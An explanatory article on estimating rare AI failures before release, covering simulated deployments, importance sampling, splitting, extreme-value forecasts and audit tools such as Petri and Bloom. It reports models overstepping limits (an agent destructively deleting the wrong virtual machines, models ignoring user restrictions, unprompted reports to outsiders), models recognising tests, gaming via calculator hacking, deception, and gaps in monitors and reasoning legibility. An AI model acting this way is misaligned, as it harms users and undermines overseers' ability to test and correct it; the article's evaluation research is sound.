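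A model that can spot a test when asked does not necessarily think about being tested while it works. The detector recognised every task from SWE-Bench, a public coding benchmark, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning on those tasks never mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment. Its reasoning did mention this in 27% of runs on a set of tests for scheming (secretly working against its developer), in 0.018% of real conversations and in 0.007% of simulated ones. A reply below the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and unexpectedly changed files make models suspicious, and that this may explain the lower simulated figure.

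These results remove one reason to distrust the simulation, but calculator hacking shows that a forecast can fail badly even when the model doesn't detect the simulation. The judges also rely on the model's written reasoning to detect dishonesty, because an honest mistake and a lie can look the same in the final answer. If models start to reveal less of their reasoning, the judges will miss more dishonesty. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

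### Coding agents and simulated tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its next step depends on files, databases and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would be dangerous because it might do the damage that the test is supposed to predict. The booking company's records for a month contain about 1,000 cancellation requests, enough to estimate a 5% failure rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, but an agent replaying them on the live database could cancel real trips.

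OpenAI's answer is to simulate the tools with a second language model. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with the company's coding agent, Codex. When the agent runs a command, the second model generates a plausible response. The team gave this model a copy of the code as it was at the time, the original conversation, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services.

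The team tested realism by showing another model one real and one simulated ending to the same task and asking which was real. The model picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of the extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. In OpenAI's later test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulated ending was picked 42% of the time, so that simulation was somewhat easier to spot.

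A simulation can look real and still give the wrong failure rate, so it is more informative to compare its rates with those in actual use. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted that the model would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the model. In one real case, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others.

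New kinds of failure are a weak point here as well. OpenAI tested how its monitor would handle them by removing each known category from the monitor's instructions in turn. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases a severity of at least 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. Staff mainly review cases scored 3 or 4, so they probably would not have read most of these. OpenAI says it is building extra stages to pick out unusual cases with lower scores.

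### Testing with public conversations

OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, with its own judges, on conversations that outsiders can't see. Outside commentators have mostly discussed the results, not the accuracy of the forecasts. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi describes the findings on ordinary prompts as "fully mundane alignment concerns" and finds the graph of the coding results hard to read. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi takes Sol's tendency to ignore users' restrictions more seriously.

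Researchers without access to private records can replay public conversations. WildChat contains a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting their chats be published. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies in about 100,000 of these chats, then compared the failure rates with those in real use.

The WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of roughly three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. For the three models in the main study, the average error was 2.44 times with WildChat and 1.75 times with OpenAI's own recent conversations. This is better than one might expect from chats that were two to three years old. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking even showed up in the WildChat tests at about the real rate, although the models that produced the original chats never did it. But a threefold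 error is too large for close comparisons. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would do better in a category only 64% of the time.

The errors for failures in agents' work are about 37 times larger than the others, which is hard to reconcile with the study's average error of 3.6 times across all eight kinds of misalignment. Six of the eight kinds involve agents' work, so the average error for those six could be at most about 4.5 times. Sheahan and Carroll presumably calculated the two figures differently.

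Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge modestly raised the average error for misalignment, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, roughly tripling, because the judge could no longer see signs of uncertainty in the reasoning.

### The agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether anything in the answer was misaligned, without a fixed list of failures. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two tests ranked these 11 models in almost the same order, agreeing on 53 of the 55 pairs. The rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 means the same order.

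The two methods may agree because ordinary chats reveal a general tendency to behave well or badly, which also shows up when the stakes are high. If so, an outside auditor could learn something about dangerous behaviour from everyday prompts that cost little to run. But Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failures, such as making things up or agreeing too readily, which its invented conversations also provoke. In that case, both methods measure general quality, and neither ranking provides much evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

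The age of the models could also explain some of the agreement. Both methods show similar trends over time, and if newer models do better on almost any test, two unrelated tests could rank them similarly. The judge could also bias the results, because it is an OpenAI model and may favour answers that follow OpenAI's policies. Repeating the test with o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

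Researchers could test the pessimistic reading by recalculating Petri's scores from only its most serious failures. If the ranking still matched WildChat's among models released at about the same time, there would be a much stronger case for using everyday chats as a warning of serious misbehaviour.

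## How can failures too rare to observe be estimated?

Suppose the booking agent gets one particular cancellation request wrong once in 10,000 tries. A tester who repeats the request 1,000 times will probably see no mistake, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.3%, which is 30 times the true value.

Repeating each request more often helps, but it takes many samples. Angell and colleagues repeated their 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each, which meant drawing more than three million answers from every model. Even then, they measured the rarest failures poorly. If 10 of 10,000 answers are failures, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If none are, the probability could be anywhere from zero to 0.03%. Some statistical methods need far fewer samples, but all of them rely on extra assumptions or on access to the model.

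### Sampling from a more failure-prone model

In importance sampling, a tester draws answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered one does. Each answer gets the weight p(x)/q(x), known as the likelihood ratio. After k answers, the estimated failure probability is

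(1/k) × [h(x₁)p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(xₖ)p(xₖ)/q(xₖ)]

where h(x) is 1 if the judge labels x a failure and 0 if not. The correction works because the altered model gives answer x in a share q(x) of tries, and each time the answer counts for p(x)/q(x), so on average it contributes exactly p(x). A language model calculates these probabilities anyway as it writes, by multiplying the probabilities of the successive words.

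In a simplified example, the booking agent can get a cancellation wrong in two ways. It cancels the wrong traveller's booking 8 times in 100,000 and the whole group's booking 2 times in 100,000, for a total of one failure in 10,000. The altered agent cancels the wrong traveller's booking 20% of the time and the whole group's 10% of the time. The weights are therefore 0.00008/0.2 = 0.0004 and 0.00002/0.1 = 0.0002. In 100 answers from the altered agent, the tester should see about 20 failures of one kind and 10 of the other, which gives

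(20 × 0.0004 + 10 × 0.0002)/100 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000, as it should be. The standard error is about 16% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 385,000 answers to be as precise.

The real reduction in sampling is much smaller, because a model can word a bad answer in countless ways and nobody knows in advance how likely each one is. Angell and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity as it wrote, so that it refused less often. For each harmful request, they drew 1,000 answers from the altered model and compared the resulting estimate with one from 10,000 ordinary answers. They report matching ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have only about a 5% chance of containing such a failure. They also tried the method on flattery and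 made-up facts, using 20 leading questions for each, and it reduced sampling more for flattery, which was rarer.

The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, because it left out every request that produced no failure in 10,000 ordinary answers. For one request, the method put the failure probability of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, at 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by sampling.

### When the weights go wrong

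The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. Suppose the altered booking agent still cancels the wrong traveller's booking 20% of the time but cancels the whole group's only once in a million, a twentieth as often as the original. Each group cancellation then has a weight of 20. In 9,999 out of 10,000 sets of 100 answers, the tester will see no group cancellations and get an estimate of about 0.00008, which is a fifth too low. In the remaining set, the estimate will be about 0.2, or 2,000 times too high. The average over all the sets is still correct, but the variance is about four times that of ordinary sampling. If the altered agent never cancels the whole group's booking, the estimate is too low even on average, and the tester can't tell from the results.

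Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and point out that long answers make it worse, because the weight is the product of one factor per word. If the altered model makes every word of a failing answer 5% less likely, the answer's weight is about 169 at 100 words and about 28,500 at 200 words.

To limit the problem, Angell and colleagues blend the altered model's probabilities with the original's at every word, so any answer the original could give remains possible. They can also let the altered model write only the beginning of an answer and have the original finish it, so that the later words don't affect the weight. Both changes make failures less frequent, so the researchers search for the settings that give the least variable estimates.

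A tester can check for unstable weights with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 100 failures with equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one failure has 1,000 times the weight of each of the others, it drops to about 1.2. But the check uses only the failures that were observed, so it can't detect that a kind of failure is missing. If a tester sees 20 wrong-traveller cancellations with equal weights, the effective sample size is 20 even though the sample contains no group cancellations.

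Importance sampling also doesn't remove the judge's false alarms. The altered agent in the first example gives good answers 70% of the time instead of 99.99%, so a good answer has an average weight of about 1.4. If the judge wrongly flags one good answer in a sample of 100, the estimate goes up by 0.014, which is 140 times the true failure probability. People can easily correct this by reading the 31 or so flagged answers and removing the false alarm.

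A tester may also need examples of failures to build the altered model. Yang and colleagues note that the method of Angell and colleagues uses examples of the bad behaviour, which the tester may be unable to find. Yang and colleagues instead retrain the model with a signal that rises as its output gets closer to the failure, so they can start without any examples. They tried this on more than 300 rare events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The rarest events had a probability of one in a billion, and the researchers had reliable reference values for all of them.

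The efficiency gains were largest for events called Token Presence, in which a particular token (a word or part of a word) appears. When these events had probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the retraining. With 128 answers per estimate from GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in ten million from one in a billion, but not to detect whether an update has doubled the failure rate. It is also much easier to write a signal for the appearance of a word than for an agent that is about to delete the wrong file.

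### Reaching a failure in stages

Splitting methods keep the original model and break a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Suppose the booking agent cancels the wrong trip only if it opens the wrong reservation, overlooks the mismatched name, ignores the refund warning, skips the confirmation question and then submits the cancellation. Each step happens in a tenth of the runs that reached the previous one. The probability of the failure is the product of the five:

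1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

A tester starts 1,000 runs and keeps the 100 or so in which the agent opens the wrong reservation. The tester copies these until there are 1,000 again, lets each copy continue with new random choices, and repeats this at every step. If the copies behave independently, 5,000 partial runs give a standard error of about 21% of the true value, while ordinary sampling would need about 2.2 million full runs for the same precision. Because the tester measures every step, this method is safer than counting how often the agent opens the wrong reservation and assuming that a tenth of those slips lead to a cancellation.

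A chatbot's answer rarely has such clear steps, so a tester needs some way to tell which half-written answers are heading towards a failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that physicists and chemists use to simulate molecules. The method starts many answers with equal weights and pauses them at intervals to sort them into groups. It then gives every group about the same number of answers without changing the group's total weight. If 100 answers are under way and one is alone in its group, with a weight of 0.01, the method might replace it with 50 copies that each have a weight of 0.0002. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers that failed. It is correct on average however the tester forms the groups, but poor groups make it very noisy.

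The gains so far are modest. In one test, a small story-writing model had about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of continuing a children's story in a toxic way. The best version of the method, which grouped unfinished stories by the model's internal activity at first and by a toxicity score later, was about 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was only 0.38 times as efficient, probably because the first few words of a toxic story look much like those of any other. Even with the best version, estimates from separate runs had a standard deviation larger than the probability being estimated.

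Liu and colleagues also ran the importance-sampling method of Angell and colleagues on the same story. Judging by the spread of its 40 estimates, the method was about 0.6 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, though a single large weight can change such a figure a lot. They then compared it with the new method on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 answers per run. On the three requests in the main results, the importance-sampling estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%, compared with 14%, 16% and 26% for the new method.

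This is weak evidence against importance sampling. The failures had probabilities of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, so 1,024 ordinary answers would contain about 27, 39 and 3 of them, and the first two are common enough to measure without a special method. On those two requests, the altered model also failed less often than the original, so it can't have been well tuned for them. But the 10- to 20-fold saving evidently depends on how well a tester sets up the altered model.

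Splitting has a clearer advantage if the definition of a failure changes later. Liu and colleagues reused samples collected for one toxicity threshold with a lower threshold, which made failures between six and seven times as common. Importance sampling underestimated the new probability by 58%, because its altered model had concentrated on stories that met the original, higher threshold. Most versions of the new splitting method were within about 2%. A developer that starts to count flattery as a failure, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update, could rescore old samples from a splitting method but might have to start again with importance sampling.

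### Rare requests instead of rare answers

The methods above estimate how often one fixed prompt leads to a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead studied how often a random prompt would make a model choose a particular token. The model always picked its most probable next token, so only the prompts were random.

They used small models with one, two or four layers, and eight simple recipes for generating random prompts, such as strings of English words. To get reference values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts per recipe. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

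Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling on the prompts. They searched for prompts that made the target token more likely, then weighted each one to correct for how much the search had favoured it. This is close to red-teaming, and Wu and Hilton point out that any red-team method can produce an estimate this way if the tester can calculate the weights.

The other approach doesn't need to find any failures. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 records into more than four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than uncorrelated.

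Importance sampling gave better estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But a search for inputs that cause a failure can fail completely. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a scrambling function used in cryptography. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the function's output as random. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains an obscure clue could be similarly hard to catch by searching. This is the main reason to keep working on methods that analyze the model's internals.

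Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied a splitting method to the same problem, using the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. They report that searches over prompts often find nothing for the rarest tokens and return an estimate of zero, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. Their own method was less biased, but its estimate will be wrong if its fitted description of the model's normal internal activity is wrong.

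Which method came out ahead depended on how they scored the errors. Wu and Hilton had used a penalty of

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is the true probability and q here is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. Under penalties like this, the recombination method could win because it erred on the high side. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both errors about equally, splitting won on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. A developer worried about a catastrophe would sensibly prefer an estimate that is too high, but one that has to decide which of 50 possible failures to work on first would be better off with the less biased method.

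All these experiments concern a single token output by a tiny model, with prompts whose tokens are drawn independently. Real failures usually take many tokens, and as Wu and Hilton say, a developer who feared one particular token could block it.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A developer also needs to know how bad the worst prompt will be among the millions that users send. Jones and colleagues forecast this from a much smaller test set using extreme-value theory. Engineers use the same branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

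They give each prompt a score based on its per-prompt failure probability p:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher probability means a higher score. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For many distributions, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line once ψ is large enough:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. To find the score Q that only one prompt in n exceeds, set S(Q) equal to 1/n. Since log(1/n) is −log n, this gives −log n = aQ + b, and therefore

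Q = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper prints this formula with the sign of b reversed.) By the definition of the score, −log p = e^(−Q), so for that prompt

−log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Because a is negative, −log p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold.

Suppose a tester finds that the worst one in 100 prompts has a failure probability of one in a million, and the worst one in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. In base 10, −log p falls from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in n.

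| Worst one prompt in | −log₁₀ p | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

If the tester had tried each of 1,000 prompts once, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. The forecast is very sensitive to the measurements. If the true figure for the worst one in 1,000 were ten times higher, the last row would be 18%, and if it were ten times lower, 0.03%. Fitting the line to ten prompts instead of two makes the forecast steadier, but ten is still a small number.

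The tester also has to measure probabilities as small as one in a million. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided sampling by calculating the probability of one specific sentence containing the dangerous information. This takes a single run of the model, but it misses every other way of wording the same information. Angell and colleagues present importance sampling as a way to account for those other wordings, because it estimates the probability of any harmful answer.

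### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, from before safety training. The questions covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, another model wrote 100,000 prompts to draw out the information. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones.

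The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these large errors must involve tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points. For example, a forecast of one in a billion when the true probability is one in a million is a thousandfold error, but it may not change a decision.

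The method did better at forecasting behaviour frequency, the share of prompts on which the model fails more often than a chosen threshold. It was typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the bell curve was off by a factor of 2,000 or more. For aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every prompt once, the typical error was a factor of about 20.

In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for keywords that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts of the highest failure probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5. But the prompts failed often enough for failures to show up in 100 or 500 samples each, so the result is little evidence of how accurate the forecasts would be for one-in-a-million failures.

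They also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant. They then forecast how likely the worst of these would be to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-protecting answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. A model that picks such an answer may behave differently when it has real tools.

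### Where the forecasts could fail

The straight line applies only to prompts like those in the test set. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same source, and left changes in the mix of prompts to future work. They also never forecast to more than 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. A developer that tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion would extend the line by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but nobody has the data to check.

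Even with the right mix, the tail may not be smooth. Suppose one request in 100,000 to the booking agent involves a group reservation with a non-refundable deposit, and the agent gets half of these wrong. A test set of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including one. The ten highest scores will therefore almost always come from ordinary requests, and the line will reflect their gradual increase in difficulty but miss the sudden jump caused by the group reservations. In the sampling test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, many but not all of the tails looked straight.

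Small changes in wording can also greatly change how likely a model is to fail. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, rewording raised Llama's estimated failure probability from about one in eight million to 28%. A developer that tests only one wording of each request could be wrong by a factor of a million about how often the model will fail when users ask in their own words.

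Angell and colleagues also used the rewordings to test forecasts for unseen prompts. If a share F of test prompts have failure probabilities no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. Using 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, they accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. This test was fairly easy, because the random split put nearly every request in both groups and the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first.

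An attacker can repeat and reword the prompts that come closest to working. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't learn from earlier attempts, so their forecasts are at best a lower limit on what a determined person could achieve.

Developers can use any of these methods on their own models, but outside auditors often can't use any of them. Importance sampling requires the probability of every word under both the original and the altered model, and Angell and colleagues needed the model's weights to create the altered version. Liu and colleagues' splitting method can run without access to the model's internal activity, but it performed worse that way.

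Rare failures are even harder to estimate for agents. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying. They describe extending importance sampling to whole conversations by adding a simulated customer and multiplying the weights from all the agent's turns. But if the altered agent made each word of a failing 1,000-word conversation 5% less likely, that conversation would have a weight of about 10²². The booking company would need an altered agent that gives almost every word nearly the same probability as the original does, yet cancels the wrong trip far more often.

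## How do testers search for unknown failures, and know how many remain?

The booking company can estimate how often its agent cancels the wrong trip because somebody has thought of that failure, but it hasn't considered requests to move a booking into a dead relative's name. To discover failures like that, testers need something to guide their search, and they have to decide when to stop.

### Checklists and weak slices

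The simplest guide for the search is a list of what the system should be able to do. In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, which adapted software testing methods to language models. Testers make a table with a row for each ability, such as understanding negation, and a column for each of three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a city, and checks that the output stays the same. A directional test makes a change that should push the output one way. For example, adding a complaint to a hotel review shouldn't make a model rate it as more positive. Testers then use templates to turn each test idea into hundreds of cases.

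In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people who didn't. CheckList's table makes gaps easy to see, but only for abilities someone included as a row.

Slice discovery starts from test results instead. Software converts each case into a list of numbers, as Clio does with summaries of conversations, and looks for groups of similar cases, or slices, with unusually many errors. Domino, a 2022 method from Eyuboglu and colleagues, also describes each slice in words. In a trial with 1,235 weak slices the researchers already knew about, it correctly identified 36%, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

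Some of the groups that such software finds will be flukes. Suppose an agent fails 5% of the time on every kind of task, and the software sorts its results into 1,000 groups of 20. About 16 groups will have a failure rate of 20% or more by chance alone. Testers therefore need to try new cases from a suspicious group before they conclude that the agent is weak there. Slice discovery also can't find weaknesses on requests that the test set doesn't contain.

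### Searches run by language models

In a typical automated search, one language model writes a new prompt, the system under test answers, a judge scores the answer, and the first model uses the score to write its next prompt. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model this way to draw offensive replies from a chatbot. In one version, most of its questions ended up asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. If a search rewards only failures, the easiest way to get a high score is to reword a prompt that has already worked.

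Newer searches therefore reward variety as well. Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) keeps a grid of kinds of harm against styles of request. Each square holds the prompt that has come closest to causing that harm in that style. The search alters a prompt from one square to fill or improve another, so it can't succeed by repeating one kind of prompt. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how many of six threat categories a search triggers, how far its prompts are from known ones, and whether the failures it finds recur when testers try again. But two very different prompts can expose the same fault, so some of this variety may be superficial.

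### Surrogate models for simulators

For machines such as cars and drones, each test may be a slow run of a detailed simulator. Testers can choose which runs are worth doing by using a surrogate model, a fast approximation that predicts how a run will turn out. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of a car following another that may brake suddenly. Most combinations of distance and speed are safe, but a small region of them leads to a collision.

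DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, uses a surrogate called a Gaussian process, which predicts a result and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. After a few simulator runs, testers use the surrogate to estimate roughly where the boundary between safe driving and collisions lies. They then run the simulator near that boundary, update the surrogate with the results, and repeat.

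This works well when similar situations have similar outcomes, as they usually do for small changes in distance and speed. Outcomes are less consistent for requests in words. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a single request could make a failure millions of times as likely. Even with a simulator, testers who use a surrogate can end up searching the wrong region, and DNV warns against relying on one too heavily for drone tests, which involve many more variables than the car example.

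### How Petri audits a model

Anthropic's Petri is a widely used tool for open-ended searches. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes five steps.

1. A researcher writes seed instructions, which describe a scenario in a few sentences. In one, the model under test advises a hospital. Its files reveal that managers will shut down any system that recommends expensive treatments, and it has access to a setting that turns off their monitoring.
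2. A second model, the auditor, writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user, and invents the results of any tools the target uses.
3. The auditor continues for several turns. If an approach fails, it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another.
4. A judge model picks out the important passages, then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user and self-preservation.
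5. Researchers read the conversations with the most worrying scores, revise the seeds, and run the tool again.

For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, so each target had 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates.

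The search also turned up behaviour that a list of harms might not have included. Some models, working as agents inside fictional companies, reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic then varied the scenarios to find out why. Models were more likely to do it when they worked independently and when the company's leaders were involved. A few still did it when the "wrongdoing" was dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents said the water was safe. This suggests that the models were responding partly to how the story was set up.

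Petri automates most of the work, but people still have to come up with the original scenarios. Anthropic found that current models are good at producing variations but poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. A researcher who never thinks of bereaved customers therefore probably won't find out how the booking agent treats them. In *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and asked outsiders to contribute more.

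The new version was also designed to make the tests harder for models to recognise. Rewritten seeds and a filter for implausible behaviour by the auditor together cut signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. But several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the realistic scenarios hid opportunities to misbehave among mundane details, and some models missed them. A lower score on a more realistic test may therefore mean only that the model didn't notice its chance to misbehave.

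Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see the tool's results as neutral. Petri's third version can test a model with the same standing instructions and surrounding software as the real product.

### From a failure to a frequency

A single Petri conversation can prove that a model is capable of deceiving a user, but not how often it does so, because a researcher chose the scenario and the auditor kept pushing. Average scores don't show how often either. Anthropic warns that Petri's scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly provoke a behaviour, a number it calls largely arbitrary. If testers doubled the share of seeds about blackmail, the average blackmail score would rise even if the model stayed the same. Comparing models on the same seeds is more useful, and Sheahan and Carroll found that Petri ranked models much as ordinary chats did.

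Anthropic built a second tool, Bloom, to measure one behaviour at a time. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, explain that a researcher supplies a description of the behaviour and, if possible, some example conversations. One model works out what the description means and writes many scenarios, another acts them out with the target, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7. (Some of the papers on rare failures use a similar name for the per-prompt failure probability, which is a different quantity.)

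To check Bloom, Gupta and colleagues gave models secret instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways. Bloom distinguished these models from normal ones in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the normal model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

Bloom's rates don't measure how often a behaviour occurs in real use, because a model writes the scenarios to provoke it and each conversation continues until it appears or the turns run out. The rates also depend on which model acts out the scenarios. For a habit of growing increasingly cheerful, the average scores of the altered and normal models differed by about one point when GPT-5 ran the conversations and by about six when other models did.

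When an adaptive attack finds no failures, the rule of three doesn't apply to the number of prompts. Each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones, so 500 prompts are not 500 independent tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) asks developers to state whether they are counting prompts or whole campaigns, and to report how many independent trials they ran.

Once testers have found a failure, they can estimate how often it occurs by writing a definition of it and having a judge look for it in a large random sample of real traffic.

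The other way is importance sampling, which weights each test to correct for how often the search included that kind of request. Suppose the booking company runs 1,000 tests: 500 random real requests and 500 group reservations. Group reservations make up about 50% of the tests but only 0.1% of real use, so each one gets a weight of about 0.1%/50%, or 0.002, and every other request gets a weight of about 2. If the agent gets 25 group reservations wrong, they contribute 25 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.005%, to its overall failure rate.

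DNV uses the same kind of mixture, with the surrogate choosing the targeted tests. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real use, q(x) its probability under the targeted search, and α the share of tests that come from the search. The weight is

p(x) / (αq(x) + (1 − α)p(x))

The denominator is always at least (1 − α)p(x), so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). Even if 90% of the tests are targeted, no single result has a weight above ten. This limits the error in the estimate when the search undersamples a region where failures occur.

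The calculation requires p(x), the frequency of each situation in real use. Engineers can estimate how often cars follow each other at a given distance and speed, but nobody knows how often a hospital will give an AI system both a memo about shutting it down and the means to prevent the shutdown. Testers therefore can't reweight a Petri conversation in this way.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

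After a long search, testers would like to know how much they have missed. If they have a random sample of failures, they can use a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while trying to break Germany's Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) recounts. They sort the n failures into types and count the types that occur exactly once, called singletons. If there are f₁ singletons, the Good–Turing estimate is

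chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ f₁/n

Suppose the booking company draws 500 failures at random from its records. They fall into 60 types, and 20 of those types occur only once. The estimate is 20/500, or 4%.

This works because the next failure to arrive is in nearly the same position as a failure picked at random from the 500 and treated as the last to arrive. That failure would have been new only if no other failure in the sample had the same type, which is true of 20 of the 500. The chance that the next failure is a new type is therefore about 20 in 500, or 4%.

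The 4% is a share of failures, not requests. The company's agent fails about 11,000 times a month, so roughly 440 of those failures would be of types missing from the sample. The estimate doesn't show how severe they are. They could all be harmless, or they could include another irreversible cancellation.

With these numbers, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 6.5%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a much looser guarantee that holds for any mix of types. For 500 failures, the estimate is only guaranteed to be within about 23 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. To get within one point, the company would need about 257,000 failures.

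The error can also be large relative to the missing share. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate that share to within a given percentage of its value for every possible mix of types. Good–Turing is accurate when there are many rare types, as is usual in a long tail. It is inaccurate when each type is, say, half as common as the one before, because a sample then contains very few singletons. If the sample contains none, the estimate is zero even though unseen types may exist.

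A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of types. If S types have appeared, and f₂ of them appeared exactly twice, then

total number of types ≥ S + f₁²/(2f₂)

If 10 of the company's 60 types appeared twice, the total is at least 60 + 400/20, or 80, so at least 20 types remain unseen.

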